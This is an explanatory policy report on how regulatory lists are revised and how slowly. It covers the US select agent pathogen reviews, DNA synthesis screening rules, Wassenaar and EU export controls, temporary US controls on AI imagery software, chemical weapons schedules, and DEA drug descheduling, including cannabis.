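The cycle took 1,766 days, and 65% of them fell between the committee's last meeting and the proposal.

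The departments removed five agents. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause the livestock disease brucellosis and sometimes infect people. HHS cited low mortality, rare spread between people and effective treatment. APHIS thought the bacteria were unlikely to be used as weapons, and agreed with researchers that the rules had held back work on vaccines for wildlife. *Brucella abortus* infects bison as well as cattle, so a vaccine that works in wild herds would also protect ranchers. CDC received 335 comments on its 2020 notice, of which 325 favoured removing at least one of the species and two favoured keeping them.

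APHIS also removed African horse sickness virus and *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a plant pathogen. One commenter objected that the horse virus is often fatal, that insects able to carry it live in the United States, and that no vaccine is available there. APHIS replied that, under the Act, likely use in bioterrorism matters as well as how deadly a disease is. It added that the virus is hard to use deliberately because it needs an insect to spread it, and that other countries have vaccines. The answer is reasonable, but it relies on the government obtaining a foreign vaccine in an emergency, which the commenter said could take months.

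The review turned down several other changes:

- CDC considered adding four hantaviruses, a group of viruses that can cause severe disease in people, and decided against it because they seldom spread directly from person to person.
- The 2020 notices raised the removal of several other agents, including a weakened anthrax strain and Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus. The departments did not propose removing either.
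- Three commenters wanted HHS to remove clade I, the more heavily regulated branch of the monkeypox virus. HHS said it needed more data and would return to the question at the next review.
- HHS proposed taking the bacteria that make botulinum toxin out of Tier 1. It still agreed in the final rule that they did not meet the standard, but left them there because separate rules for the bacteria and the toxin would confuse laboratories and inspectors.

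HHS moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, although nine of the ten commenters on that proposal opposed it. HHS cited the virus's spread between people and a fatality rate it estimated at 40% to 100%. Every institution registered to hold Nipah already had Tier 1 measures in place because it held other Tier 1 agents, so the upgrade cost little, and the delay since CDC first raised the idea in March 2020 probably did little harm.

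### How two years became five

APHIS maintains that it met the duty because the review was "initiated within 2 years of the completion of the previous biennial review". On that reading, the two-year limit doesn't apply while a review is under way, so a department could spend five years on one review, wait almost two more before starting the next, and never be late. This is hard to reconcile with CDC's description of the duty, which is to review and republish the list at least every two years.

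The public record suggests a cycle of about five years. CDC began a review in July 2010, another in February 2015 and the next in March 2020, at intervals of 55 and 61 months.

CDC's account of the latest review lists no steps between the committee's last meeting in December 2020 and the proposal in January 2024. The COVID-19 pandemic may have caused the delay, since CDC was at the centre of the federal response, but the departments also added to the work by combining the list changes with new rules on reporting discoveries of listed agents, inactivating samples and treating laboratory waste. Commenters mostly supported the list changes but raised legal and practical objections to many of the other rules. The departments then split the package and finished the list first, which CDC said would "avoid any unnecessary delay". If they had split it at the start, the *Brucella* decision might have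 come years earlier.

Sharing the list between two departments adds work too. APHIS did not propose the Nipah change for its own copy of the overlap list, an omission it called "an inadvertent oversight", and had to add it in the final rule.

### What the date forced the departments to do

The two-year review did make the departments consider whether each entry still belonged on the list. This matters most for removals, because few officials have a reason to look for entries to remove. The entry for two inactive relatives of fentanyl stayed in the federal drug regulations for 24 years after their control had lapsed. Under the two-year review, *Brucella* researchers had a scheduled chance to make their case, and CDC had to respond publicly.

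The review date did not force the departments to decide by any particular time. An entry stays in force however late its review is, so a department that delays loses nothing. DEA's emergency drug listings, by contrast, lapse if DEA misses the expiry date. Automatic expiry would be dangerous for a list that includes smallpox. A milder rule could require a final decision within, for example, a year of the advisory committee's last meeting, and let the agency miss that deadline only if it published its reasons.

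A scheduled review can also leave an entry unchanged. HHS kept the botulinum bacteria in Tier 1 even though it thought they did not qualify, which the law allows.

The departments do not appear to have changed the list since January 2025. The remaining provisions of the 2024 proposal were "still in progress and under deliberation" when the departments published the final rules. In September 2026 they asked for comments on a standard form for reporting discoveries of unregistered agents, according to WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). Under APHIS's reading of the duty, the next review must begin by 17 December 2026, counting from the final rules.

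### An addition outside the cycle

HHS can add an agent at any time, and it did so while the latest review was stalled. On 17 November 2021 it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, and SARS-CoV, the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. The entry covers viruses made by deliberately modifying SARS-CoV-2 to include genetic material for SARS-CoV's virulence factors, the features that help it cause disease. Of the two original viruses, only SARS-CoV was already a select agent.

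HHS used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. US administrative law allows this when an agency has good cause to skip the usual notice. HHS published the permanent rule on 3 March 2023, more than 15 months after the interim one. Unlike a temporary drug listing, an interim rule has no expiry date, so HHS had no deadline for replacing it.

The listing came 20 months after CDC opened its regular review and 26 months before it published the resulting proposal. CDC could therefore change the list during the pandemic when it considered a change urgent. The removal of *Brucella*, which had near-unanimous support but was not urgent, waited.

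### Organism names and engineered biology

Most entries on the list name a species or another group of organisms. That works well when the danger is a natural pathogen that laboratories can identify, but tests cannot always distinguish a listed pathogen from an excluded relative. CDC excluded clade II of the monkeypox virus from the rules in 2012 because it did not pose a severe enough threat. During the 2022 outbreak, many diagnostic tests could not tell the clades apart, so laboratories had to treat samples of unknown clade as select agents. HHS considered rewriting the entry to name only clade I, but kept the broader name partly for this reason.

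In the 2024 rule, HHS also broadened an entry by replacing "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus*, so the entry covers any virus that scientists classify in that genus, including species not yet discovered. This resembles a generic definition of a drug family, except that taxonomists decide which viruses belong to the genus and can later reclassify them.

Engineered organisms are harder to fit into either kind of entry. An organism made from parts of several others may have no species name, and an altered version of a listed species may be harmless but still match that species' entry. The 2021 rule dealt with this by describing how a virus was made and what had been added to it, but HHS could write that description only because it already had a particular combination in mind.

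One commenter on the 2024 proposal argued that lists no longer suit a threat that includes engineered and unknown organisms, and asked for a risk-based programme. HHS replied that the statute requires a list, but said it might consider more tiers at the next review. Another commenter wanted the rules to cover more of the genetic material from which a listed agent could be made. HHS agreed that newer technology is making it easier to synthesise dangerous agents and said it would study the risk, but did not change the rules.

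An alternative is to define a select agent by its genetic sequence. In 2010, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would be dangerous, and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. An organism's ability to cause disease depends on interactions among many genes and on the host it infects. The committee thought sequences could be used more narrowly to decide whether a particular organism falls within an entry that already names its species. It also suggested flagging certain sequences for attention without treating them as select agents.

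DEA had an easier task in predicting the effects of fentanyl's relatives from their structure, though even that class included some inactive compounds. Biologists can predict much more from sequences now than in 2010, so the committee's forecast may be out of date. But recent US policy on synthetic DNA suggests that a rule based on function is still hard to apply.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

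Companies that make DNA for laboratories can check each order for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The US government first published voluntary guidance on this screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. Officials were to consider updating the framework every two years, or as appropriate, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University.

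The framework's screening standard was due to change on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes the change as a shift "from resemblance to function". Companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance on applying the new standard.

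By then the framework was overdue for replacement. On 5 May 2025 President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking the White House whether a new version existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. The 90-day deadline therefore worked no better than the two-year duty to review the pathogen list.

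The new US DNA screening policy is stricter than the framework it replaced, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

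The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test the screening software. NIST can probably revise a technical list faster than CDC can amend a regulation, but its duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money will arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays an article in *Science*.

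Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing orders with databases of known pathogens becomes less reliable as AI helps scientists design sequences unlike those in nature. His company would benefit from rules that bind its cheaper competitors, but the limitation applies to any list built from known examples. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends building on the benchmarks NIST is developing to test what screening systems can do. Such a benchmark can include new designs without anyone first having to name an organism.

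The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a future president could revoke it. Senate bill S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, and the House has a related bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills, give the department a year to write binding rules and require a review every two years. The November policy calls for one at least every four years. Unless Congress also sets a deadline for finishing each review, the department could take too long, as APHIS has.

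## How are export control lists updated when states must agree?

The Wassenaar Arrangement revises its export control lists nearly every year, far more often than American officials revise the pathogen list, but any one of its 42 states can block a change. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that wanted new controls have increasingly adopted them without waiting for the arrangement to agree. These controls can take effect sooner, but they apply to fewer exporters.

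### From proposal to law

A change starts when a government proposes it to the other members. Technical specialists from the member states work on the wording in an Experts Group, and all members normally decide at their annual plenary in Vienna around the start of December. If no state objects, each government has to write the agreed text into its own law.

Export lists need frequent review because many entries set a performance limit that ordinary products eventually reach. For example, US controls on software and technology for computers applied above 15 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. By 2023, companies could link eight processors without special know-how, and the Commerce Department expected a single processor to reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year and 2.5 by 2025. Eight linked processors would reach 16 and then 20, so the department raised the limit to 24, according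 to the Federal Register (2023).

Governments seldom announce when they submit a proposal, so firm dates exist mainly for the second half of the process.

| Change | Members agreed | National or EU law | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four technologies, United States | December 2021 | August 2022 | 8 months |
| The other 2021 changes, United States | December 2021 | February 2023 | 14 months |
| The 2025 changes, European Union | 4 December 2025 | 20 November 2026 | 11.5 months |

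The American dates come from the Commerce Department's rule of February 2023. If a government submits a proposal in March and the plenary adopts it that December, adoption takes nine months and the whole process takes 17 to 23 months. Each missed plenary adds a year.

Much of the second half is spent waiting for officials to draft a rule. The US Commerce Department prioritized four technologies and finished work on them six months before the rest. The European Commission collects the decisions of several international groups into one annual update. It adopted the latest update on 14 September 2026, more than nine months after the Wassenaar plenary, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object.

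### What Russia has blocked, and what has passed

The Wassenaar Arrangement held no full plenary in 2020 or 2021 because of the pandemic. Its members met again nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and they still adopted new controls. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) mentions supersonic flight technology and a type of motor for submarines.

*Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, but that the arrangement and similar groups still made incremental updates in 2025. One common account, given by Helder (2025) in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, is therefore slightly too strong in saying that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since the invasion.

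The December 2025 plenary fits that description. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated and clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems that they no longer thought had military significance. Unlike the 2022 statement, this one mentions no new controls, but the chair chooses what to include, so the omission is only weak evidence that none passed.

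Neither statement mentions a veto, and the public evidence for Russia's role is second-hand. Even the European Commission, whose member states took part in the talks, referred in its January 2024 white paper to "reports" that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. But several governments later adopted the same controls on their own, which they would have had little reason to do if the arrangement had agreed to them.

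Other groups of states can still tighten their lists. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and does not include Russia, recently extended its control on machines that build DNA and RNA. It lowered the threshold from chains longer than 1,500 bases to 500, according to the National Law Review (2026). This example doesn't prove that Wassenaar would do the same without Russia, since other members may also have had doubts about some of the blocked items.

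The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026. It did not appear to have announced any results by 4 December.

### How the European Union got around the veto

Under EU law, the Commission may update the common control list, but its changes must reflect commitments that member states have accepted under a treaty or an international export control group. While Wassenaar was deadlocked, the Commission had no new commitments to work from.

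The European Commission's 2024 white paper proposed that member states commit to controls that Wassenaar had discussed but not adopted, and that the Commission then add those items to the EU list. The member states made the first such commitments on 23 May 2025. That November, the EU list gained a "500 series" of entries that apply only in the EU, including quantum computers and very powerful chips.

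This is a generous reading of a law meant to follow international agreement, because the states making the commitment were mostly making it to each other. It was easier to defend politically, since 26 of the 27 EU countries belong to Wassenaar and the texts had been discussed there.

On 15 April 2026 the member states accepted more commitments, and Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 made them law from 20 November 2026, about seven months later. The additions include equipment for making the most advanced chips, a type of 3D printer for explosives and propellants, and some power electronics.

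The regulation also covers less powerful chips than before. The 2025 entry starts at a total processing performance (a measure of peak computing power) of 6,000. The new entry covers data-centre chips between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made with an advanced manufacturing process.

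A data-centre chip that scores 3,000 and has a die area of 500 square millimetres would have a density of 6.0 and need a licence. At 520 square millimetres, its density would be about 5.8 and the new entry wouldn't apply. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the control by using more silicon, although that would raise its costs. Nvidia's A800 shows that chip companies redesign products around such limits.

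EU rules also made the Russian veto partly self-defeating. With some exceptions, EU sanctions ban sales to Russia of anything on the common control list, so each new 500-series entry automatically extends the ban.

### Matching lists in other countries

SIPRI reports that a growing number of states have adopted controls that Wassenaar members discussed but could not agree on. Norway, which is outside the EU, bases its list on the EU's and is expected to copy the 2026 changes.

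The United States gives other governments a reason to match its list. American export rules can apply to goods made abroad, for example when they depend on American technology. The rules in eCFR's *Regional stability* exempt certain chipmaking equipment exported from a country with "equivalent" controls. That country must list the same item and apply the same licensing policy, and the exporter can't have its headquarters or parent company in Macau or a group of countries that includes China. A government that copies the American control can therefore make the licensing decisions itself.

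### Speed against coverage

A new entry in the Wassenaar lists is meant to apply in all 42 member states. A 500-series entry applies in the 27 EU states, 26 of which are Wassenaar members. It doesn't cover the other 16 Wassenaar members, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, unless they adopt a similar control. China isn't a Wassenaar member, so neither kind of entry binds its exporters.

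How much this matters depends on who makes the item. Firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, and those three governments can restrict supply without the agreement of the other 39. A small group of states would have much less effect if it restricted software that competent programmers can write anywhere. Controlling that software could cost domestic companies sales while buyers got a similar product elsewhere.

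Partial lists also lose some influence outside the arrangement. Its secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the secretariat, describes the lists as "a public good" that any government may use. A country that copies them will miss every control that Russia blocked. An exporter working in several countries has to check several lists, whose definitions may differ slightly.

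The EU took 22 months to get from its January 2024 white paper to the first 500-series entries, within the range estimated for an ordinary Wassenaar change. The Commission spent part of that time finding a legal route, which it could reuse in 2026. The Wassenaar process would probably not have produced these controls, so late controls in 27 countries were still better than waiting for agreement, at least for equipment that few other countries make.

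A partial list is also easier to correct. The 2026 regulation dropped the general control on technology for developing quantum computers one year after the EU introduced it. This did not require Russia's consent, whereas a change to the Wassenaar lists would.

### An American control with an expiry date

The United States had created a way to act alone years before the stalemate. On 13 April 2012 the Commerce Department added the 0Y521 series, a group of temporary entries, to the Commerce Control List. The "Y" is a placeholder for the letter that shows the type of item, so 0A521 is for equipment and 0D521 is for software. The "5" marks a control that only the United States applies, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), an alert by a law firm that advises exporters.

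The procedure has six steps:

1. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that keeps the list, finds a sensitive item that no entry covers. This often happens when a company asks for an official ruling on its product.
2. The Commerce Department determines that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies control. The Defense and State Departments must agree.
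3. BIS publishes a rule describing the item. Exporters then need a licence for almost every country.
4. The control lasts one year. During that time the government should find a permanent entry, propose the control to Wassenaar or a similar group, or decide that the item needs no entry.
5. BIS may extend the control twice, by a year each time, but only if the government has made a proposal to the international group.
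6. After three years the control ends unless the Under Secretary who heads BIS finds that keeping it serves national security or foreign policy. BIS must publish that decision.

An item that drops off the Commerce Control List becomes "EAR99", the label for goods that the export regulations cover but the list doesn't name. Exporters can send most EAR99 goods to most countries without a licence, although catch-all rules on weapons uses still apply.

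Like DEA's emergency power over drugs, the series lets an agency act on limited evidence and allows extra time only if the agency has started work on a lasting control. BIS can move faster than DEA because it doesn't have to give 30 days' notice or invite comments first. Exporters also can't use its normal appeals process. To make a control last, DEA needs a decision from other American officials, while BIS is supposed to persuade 41 foreign governments.

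Some commenters on the July 2011 draft rule thought three years was too long. The agency replied in the 2012 rule that international negotiations needed the time and that three years might occasionally be too short, so it added the Under Secretary's power to extend the period. It also said it didn't expect to list many items this way.

It seems to have kept to that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these items, describes only two. One is an epoxy designed to hide sensitive components from X-ray and terahertz imaging. BIS listed it in November 2015 with an expiry date one year later. The table also has reserved entries that probably held earlier items. BIS never changed the epoxy's expiry date, so the control appears to have lapsed in 2016, but the entry was still in the table in June 2026.

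### The software that analyses satellite images

The other item was certain software that trains a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of AI model often used to recognise images, to find objects in geospatial imagery and in three-dimensional maps called point clouds. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed it as 0D521 on 6 January 2020, in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). From that day, exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada. Akin Gump calls this the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

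The entry covered a program only if it met four conditions:

- it gave users a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- it adjusted those examples to a standard size, colour and orientation;
- it trained the network on them;
- it used the trained network to find the object by matching its "rotational pattern".

The entry covered only programs that did all four things, which kept it narrow but left obvious ways around it. Going by the text alone, a developer could avoid the control by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands.

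Exporters worried more that the terms were unclear. Akin Gump pointed out that BIS had not defined "geospatial" or explained the security problem that required immediate control. A broad reading might cover laser scans from cars, or even phone videos with location data. Sharing the source code with most foreign nationals in the United States also required a licence, even if they had written it. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022), the control met with "backlash and confusion" from industry.

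BIS took comments for two months after the control began, but it renewed the entry twice without changing the wording. The delays after that were mostly outside its control:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 January 2020 | BIS lists the software for one year |
| During 2020 | The US government submits its proposal, but Wassenaar does not formally meet |
| 6 January 2021 | First extension |
| During 2021 | Wassenaar holds limited talks and does not settle the proposal |
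| 6 January 2022 | Second extension, to 6 January 2023 |
| 30 November to 1 December 2022 | Wassenaar holds its first full plenary since 2019 |
| 6 January 2023 | The control is due to end |

BIS gave these reasons in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) and *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The pandemic therefore used up two of the three years, and the only full plenary took place five weeks before the deadline.

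The control almost certainly lapsed on 6 January 2023, and the software became EAR99. The chair's list of new controls from the 2022 plenary doesn't include it, although that list gives only examples. BIS had to publish any further extension in the Federal Register, but a June 2026 copy of the table, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still shows the 2023 date and no amendment after January 2022. BIS doesn't seem to have announced the lapse. Anyone who reads the table without checking the date column might think the software still needs a licence.

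It isn't clear why the proposal failed. Russia may have blocked it in 2022, other members may have shared the exporters' doubts about the definition, or American officials may have lost interest. The Under Secretary could have kept the control without foreign agreement, so the government presumably decided that an American-only control was no longer worth having. If so, the expiry date worked as intended by ending a weak control that nobody was willing to defend.

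The same rule would also have ended a useful control just because officials were busy. The sequence does show that three years is short for an international process that normally takes up to two years and in which decisions are made only once a year.

### The 2018 law on emerging technologies

Congress gave the Commerce Department a second route in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the department to lead other agencies in finding "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and to control their export. Unlike the 0Y521 series, which is optional, this is a standing duty to look for gaps in the list.

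The department began in November 2018 by asking for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI and machine learning. That gave companies a chance to object early. But according to Akin Gump, speculation about sweeping controls had begun well before the notice, and the broad categories added to it. Under section 1758, BIS would normally have to publish a proposed control for comment before imposing it. Akin Gump suspects that BIS used 0D521 for the imagery software because it wanted the control to take effect immediately.

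Both routes require the government to seek agreement from the relevant international group. Akin Gump says both also give the government three years to drop an American-only control or decide that it is still necessary. The main practical difference is therefore at the start, where section 1758 is slower but lets the public check the wording. That check might have helped with 0D521, whose critics complained mostly about undefined terms.

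Section 1758 has also been useful after states have agreed on a control. Wassenaar had already approved controls on the four technologies that BIS moved ahead of the others in August 2022. These technologies met the section's criteria, and BIS used the law to bring the agreed controls into force sooner.

American officials have since relied on national entries that don't expire automatically. The export regulations in force in June 2026 required a licence for a range of quantum items and for technology used to make a new type of transistor. Those requirements don't have the one-year time limit that applies to 0Y521 items. The 0Y521 table has not changed since January 2022. BIS seems to have concluded that a temporary control makes little sense when Wassenaar is unlikely to adopt a permanent one.

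### A treaty that allows a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires wide agreement to change its lists but doesn't give each state a veto. Member states must declare certain activities involving the chemicals in its three schedules and accept inspections. If a state objects to a technical change to the schedules, the decision goes to a conference of all members, which tries to reach consensus but can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote.

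The members first changed the schedules after attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The agent belonged to a group, often called Novichoks, that the schedules did not name. Using it was already illegal because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Listing the group added the duties to declare the chemicals and admit inspectors.

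The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018. Russia, which denies responsibility for the attack, made its own proposal. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted by consensus changes based on both proposals, and they took effect for all members on 7 June 2020.

The listing took about 20 months from the first proposal, close to the estimate for an ordinary Wassenaar change, even though the attack had made it unusually urgent. The convention's main advantage was that the result covered everyone, rather than that it came quickly. Knowing that the other members could outvote it may have made Russia more willing to negotiate. Russia also got some of its own proposal onto the list.

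Wassenaar's members could not easily copy this rule. They would need Russia's consent to give up the veto, and some other governments would probably also refuse to let a majority decide what their companies may export. The convention's members had already agreed to ban chemical weapons, so they were arguing only about which chemicals to monitor. Wassenaar, by contrast, covers goods that its members want to sell, and they often disagree about which buyers are dangerous.

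## How does an item come off a list?

Removals are rare and usually happen because someone with money at stake asks for them. DEA's chronology of scheduling actions records about 105 new entries in the US drug schedules and seven removals between January 2015 and mid-November 2025. The count treats the fentanyl class as one entry and leaves out extensions, moves between schedules and temporary listings that became permanent.

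### Why lists grow

Officials seldom have to explain why a harmless item is still on a list, but they may have to explain a death if they leave a dangerous one off. Suppose a compound's listing costs 200 laboratories $5,000 a year each, or $1 million in all, and officials see a 1% chance that removing it would do $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000, which the savings would cover in under three months. But if the harm occurs, critics will blame whoever signed the removal, while each laboratory loses too little from the listing to campaign against it.

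The law also makes it harder to remove a drug from the schedules than to add one in an emergency. To remove a drug, DEA must find that it "does not meet the requirements for inclusion in any schedule", which takes the same eight-factor evaluation by the health department, HHS, and the same formal rulemaking as an ordinary listing. An emergency listing needs only three of the factors. Once DEA has made an emergency listing permanent, reversing it takes more evidence than the emergency order did.

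Removal is easier in two ways. If HHS recommends that a drug not be controlled, DEA may not keep it on the list. And because removal lifts a restriction, the rule can take effect on the day DEA publishes it.

### Seven removals in eleven years

| Substance | Use | Proposal published | Removal in effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxegol | Constipation caused by opioids | 29 October 2014 | 23 January 2015 | 86 |
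| Ioflupane | Tracer for brain scans | 3 June 2015 | 11 September 2015 | 100 |
| 6β-naltrexol | Breakdown product of the medicine naltrexone | Not given | 24 January 2020 | |
| Approved cannabidiol medicines | Epilepsy | Not given | 21 August 2020 | |
| Samidorphan | Part of a psychiatric medicine | Not given | 19 April 2021 | |
| FP-CIT | Tracer for brain scans | 4 November 2021 | 21 December 2022 | 412 |
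| Fenfluramine | Epilepsy | 19 July 2022 | 23 December 2022 | 157 |

Five of the seven were in Schedule II because its wording covers substances derived from opium or coca, whether or not anybody abuses them. All seven are medicines, diagnostic tracers or close relatives of a medicine, and none had entered the schedules through an emergency order. A company that wants to sell a medicine has a reason to press for its removal, but nobody has a similar reason to press for the removal of an inactive street drug.

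DEA removed the painkiller butorphanol from Schedule II in July 1992 but had to control it again, in Schedule IV, in October 1997.

### Fenfluramine's four years

The dates in the table start when DEA published a proposal, but most of the work comes earlier. Fenfluramine, a former diet drug, had been in Schedule IV since 1973. DEA proposed to remove it in May 1997, but doctors soon linked it to heart valve damage, and DEA withdrew the proposal in 2003. Zogenix, which wanted to sell the drug for a severe childhood epilepsy, petitioned for its removal on 18 October 2018.

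According to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) final rule, HHS completed its evaluation in April 2021 and recommended removal. DEA published its proposal 15 months later and the final rule five months after that. The process took four years and two months, and those last five months were a tenth of it. FDA had approved the medicine in June 2020, so it remained controlled for two and a half years after approval.

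DEA received one comment on its proposal to remove fenfluramine and no requests for a hearing. The commenter opposed removal, citing concerns about children and the drug's dangerous combination with the stimulant phentermine. DEA answered that patients would still need heart monitoring under FDA's rules. Removal from DEA's list therefore left in place the safeguard against the drug's main known danger. DEA estimated that at most 27 organisations held registrations to handle fenfluramine, which helps explain why so few people responded.

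The 15 months after HHS's recommendation are hard to justify, because DEA was legally bound to accept it. DEA also rarely departs from HHS's advice. GAO found that DEA followed HHS in all 84 final scheduling decisions it examined from 2020 to 2025, according to High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026).

### Cannabis since 1972

Congress put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970. Two years later the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws petitioned to move it to another schedule or remove it from the schedules entirely. DEA's predecessor refused to consider the petition, and a federal appeals court had to intervene several times before hearings began in 1986. In 1988 DEA's own administrative law judge recommended moving cannabis to Schedule II. DEA's administrator rejected the recommendation, and in 1994 the court upheld the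 refusal, 22 years after the petition. DEA turned down later petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

Much of the dispute concerned the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which the Controlled Substances Act doesn't define. A drug without such a use can't move from Schedule I to a lower schedule. DEA applied a five-part test whose requirements included adequate and well-controlled studies. These are hard to run on a Schedule I drug, so the listing itself helped prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to change it.

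In October 2022 President Biden asked for a review of how marijuana is scheduled. HHS recommended Schedule III in August 2023, using a new two-part test, according to the Drug Enforcement and Policy Center's *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* (2026). The test gives weight to medical use under state programmes. Justice Department lawyers endorsed the test in April 2024, and the department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III that May. The change of test probably mattered at least as much as any new research.

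The proposal then stalled. National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the attorney general to reschedule cannabis on 18 December 2025. On 23 April 2026, 126 days later, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed an order covering medical cannabis only. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that he used a power to schedule drugs as treaties require, which let him skip the usual findings and hearing. Congress created that power to help the United States meet its treaty obligations, and Blanche used it to loosen a control.

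Blanche could not drop cannabis from the schedules without breaching the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, which obliges governments to control it. The order adds import and export permits, which Schedule III would not otherwise require. It also provides for the government to buy licensed growers' harvests at a nominal price and sell them back, because the convention calls for a state monopoly on the wholesale trade.

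| Form of cannabis | Federal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Future FDA-approved medicines containing THC, the main intoxicant, from the plant | Schedule III |
| Cannabis under a state medical licence | Schedule III |
| Other cannabis above the legal limit for hemp, including recreational | Schedule I |
| Hemp | Not controlled |

Congress has also narrowed the definition of hemp, effective November 2026, so some products once classed as hemp now count as cannabis. Sellers of medical cannabis still have to register with DEA, and the plant remains an unapproved drug under medicines law. But these sellers gain a large tax benefit, because federal law denies ordinary business deductions to sellers of Schedule I and II drugs. DEA had registered more than 900 dispensaries by mid-November, according to the FDA Law Blog (2026).

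DEA is using the ordinary procedure to decide whether recreational cannabis should follow. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) page has transcripts of eleven days of hearings, which ended in July. DEA admitted seven outside parties, all opponents of the proposal. At least some supporters were told they didn't qualify because the proposed rule would not harm them (High Times). DEA itself defended the proposal, but a rule that admits only people whom a change would hurt favours keeping a drug in its current schedule.

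The judge paused the case on 29 September, after GAO reported that neither DEA nor FDA had adequate written procedures for evaluating drugs. GAO did not say that the cannabis evaluation was wrong. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November and that the judge had not yet made a recommendation. DEA's administrator must then decide, more than three years after HHS gave its advice.

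The faster order may not last. Opponents have asked a federal appeals court to reverse it, arguing that Blanche avoided the required procedure. According to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026), both sides have proposed 19 February 2027 as the deadline for final briefs. If the opponents win, hundreds of businesses that registered in good faith could again be dealing in a Schedule I drug.

### How export lists loosen

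Export limits need loosening more often, because an entry that sets a fixed performance figure covers more ordinary products every year. In 1995 the United States let companies sell computers with speeds of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations a second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without a licence. Successive presidents raised the limit to 85,000 million in January 2001 and 190,000 million a year later. On average, the limit doubled about every 16 months.

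Mass-market products prompted these increases. In 1999 Apple released a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that was fast enough to fall under the supercomputer rules. A 1997 law had slowed the process by making the president notify Congress and then wait 180 days before raising a limit. If computer speeds doubled every 16 months, they would rise by about 30% during that wait. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. Mass-market products also prompted the 2023 increase for computer technology.

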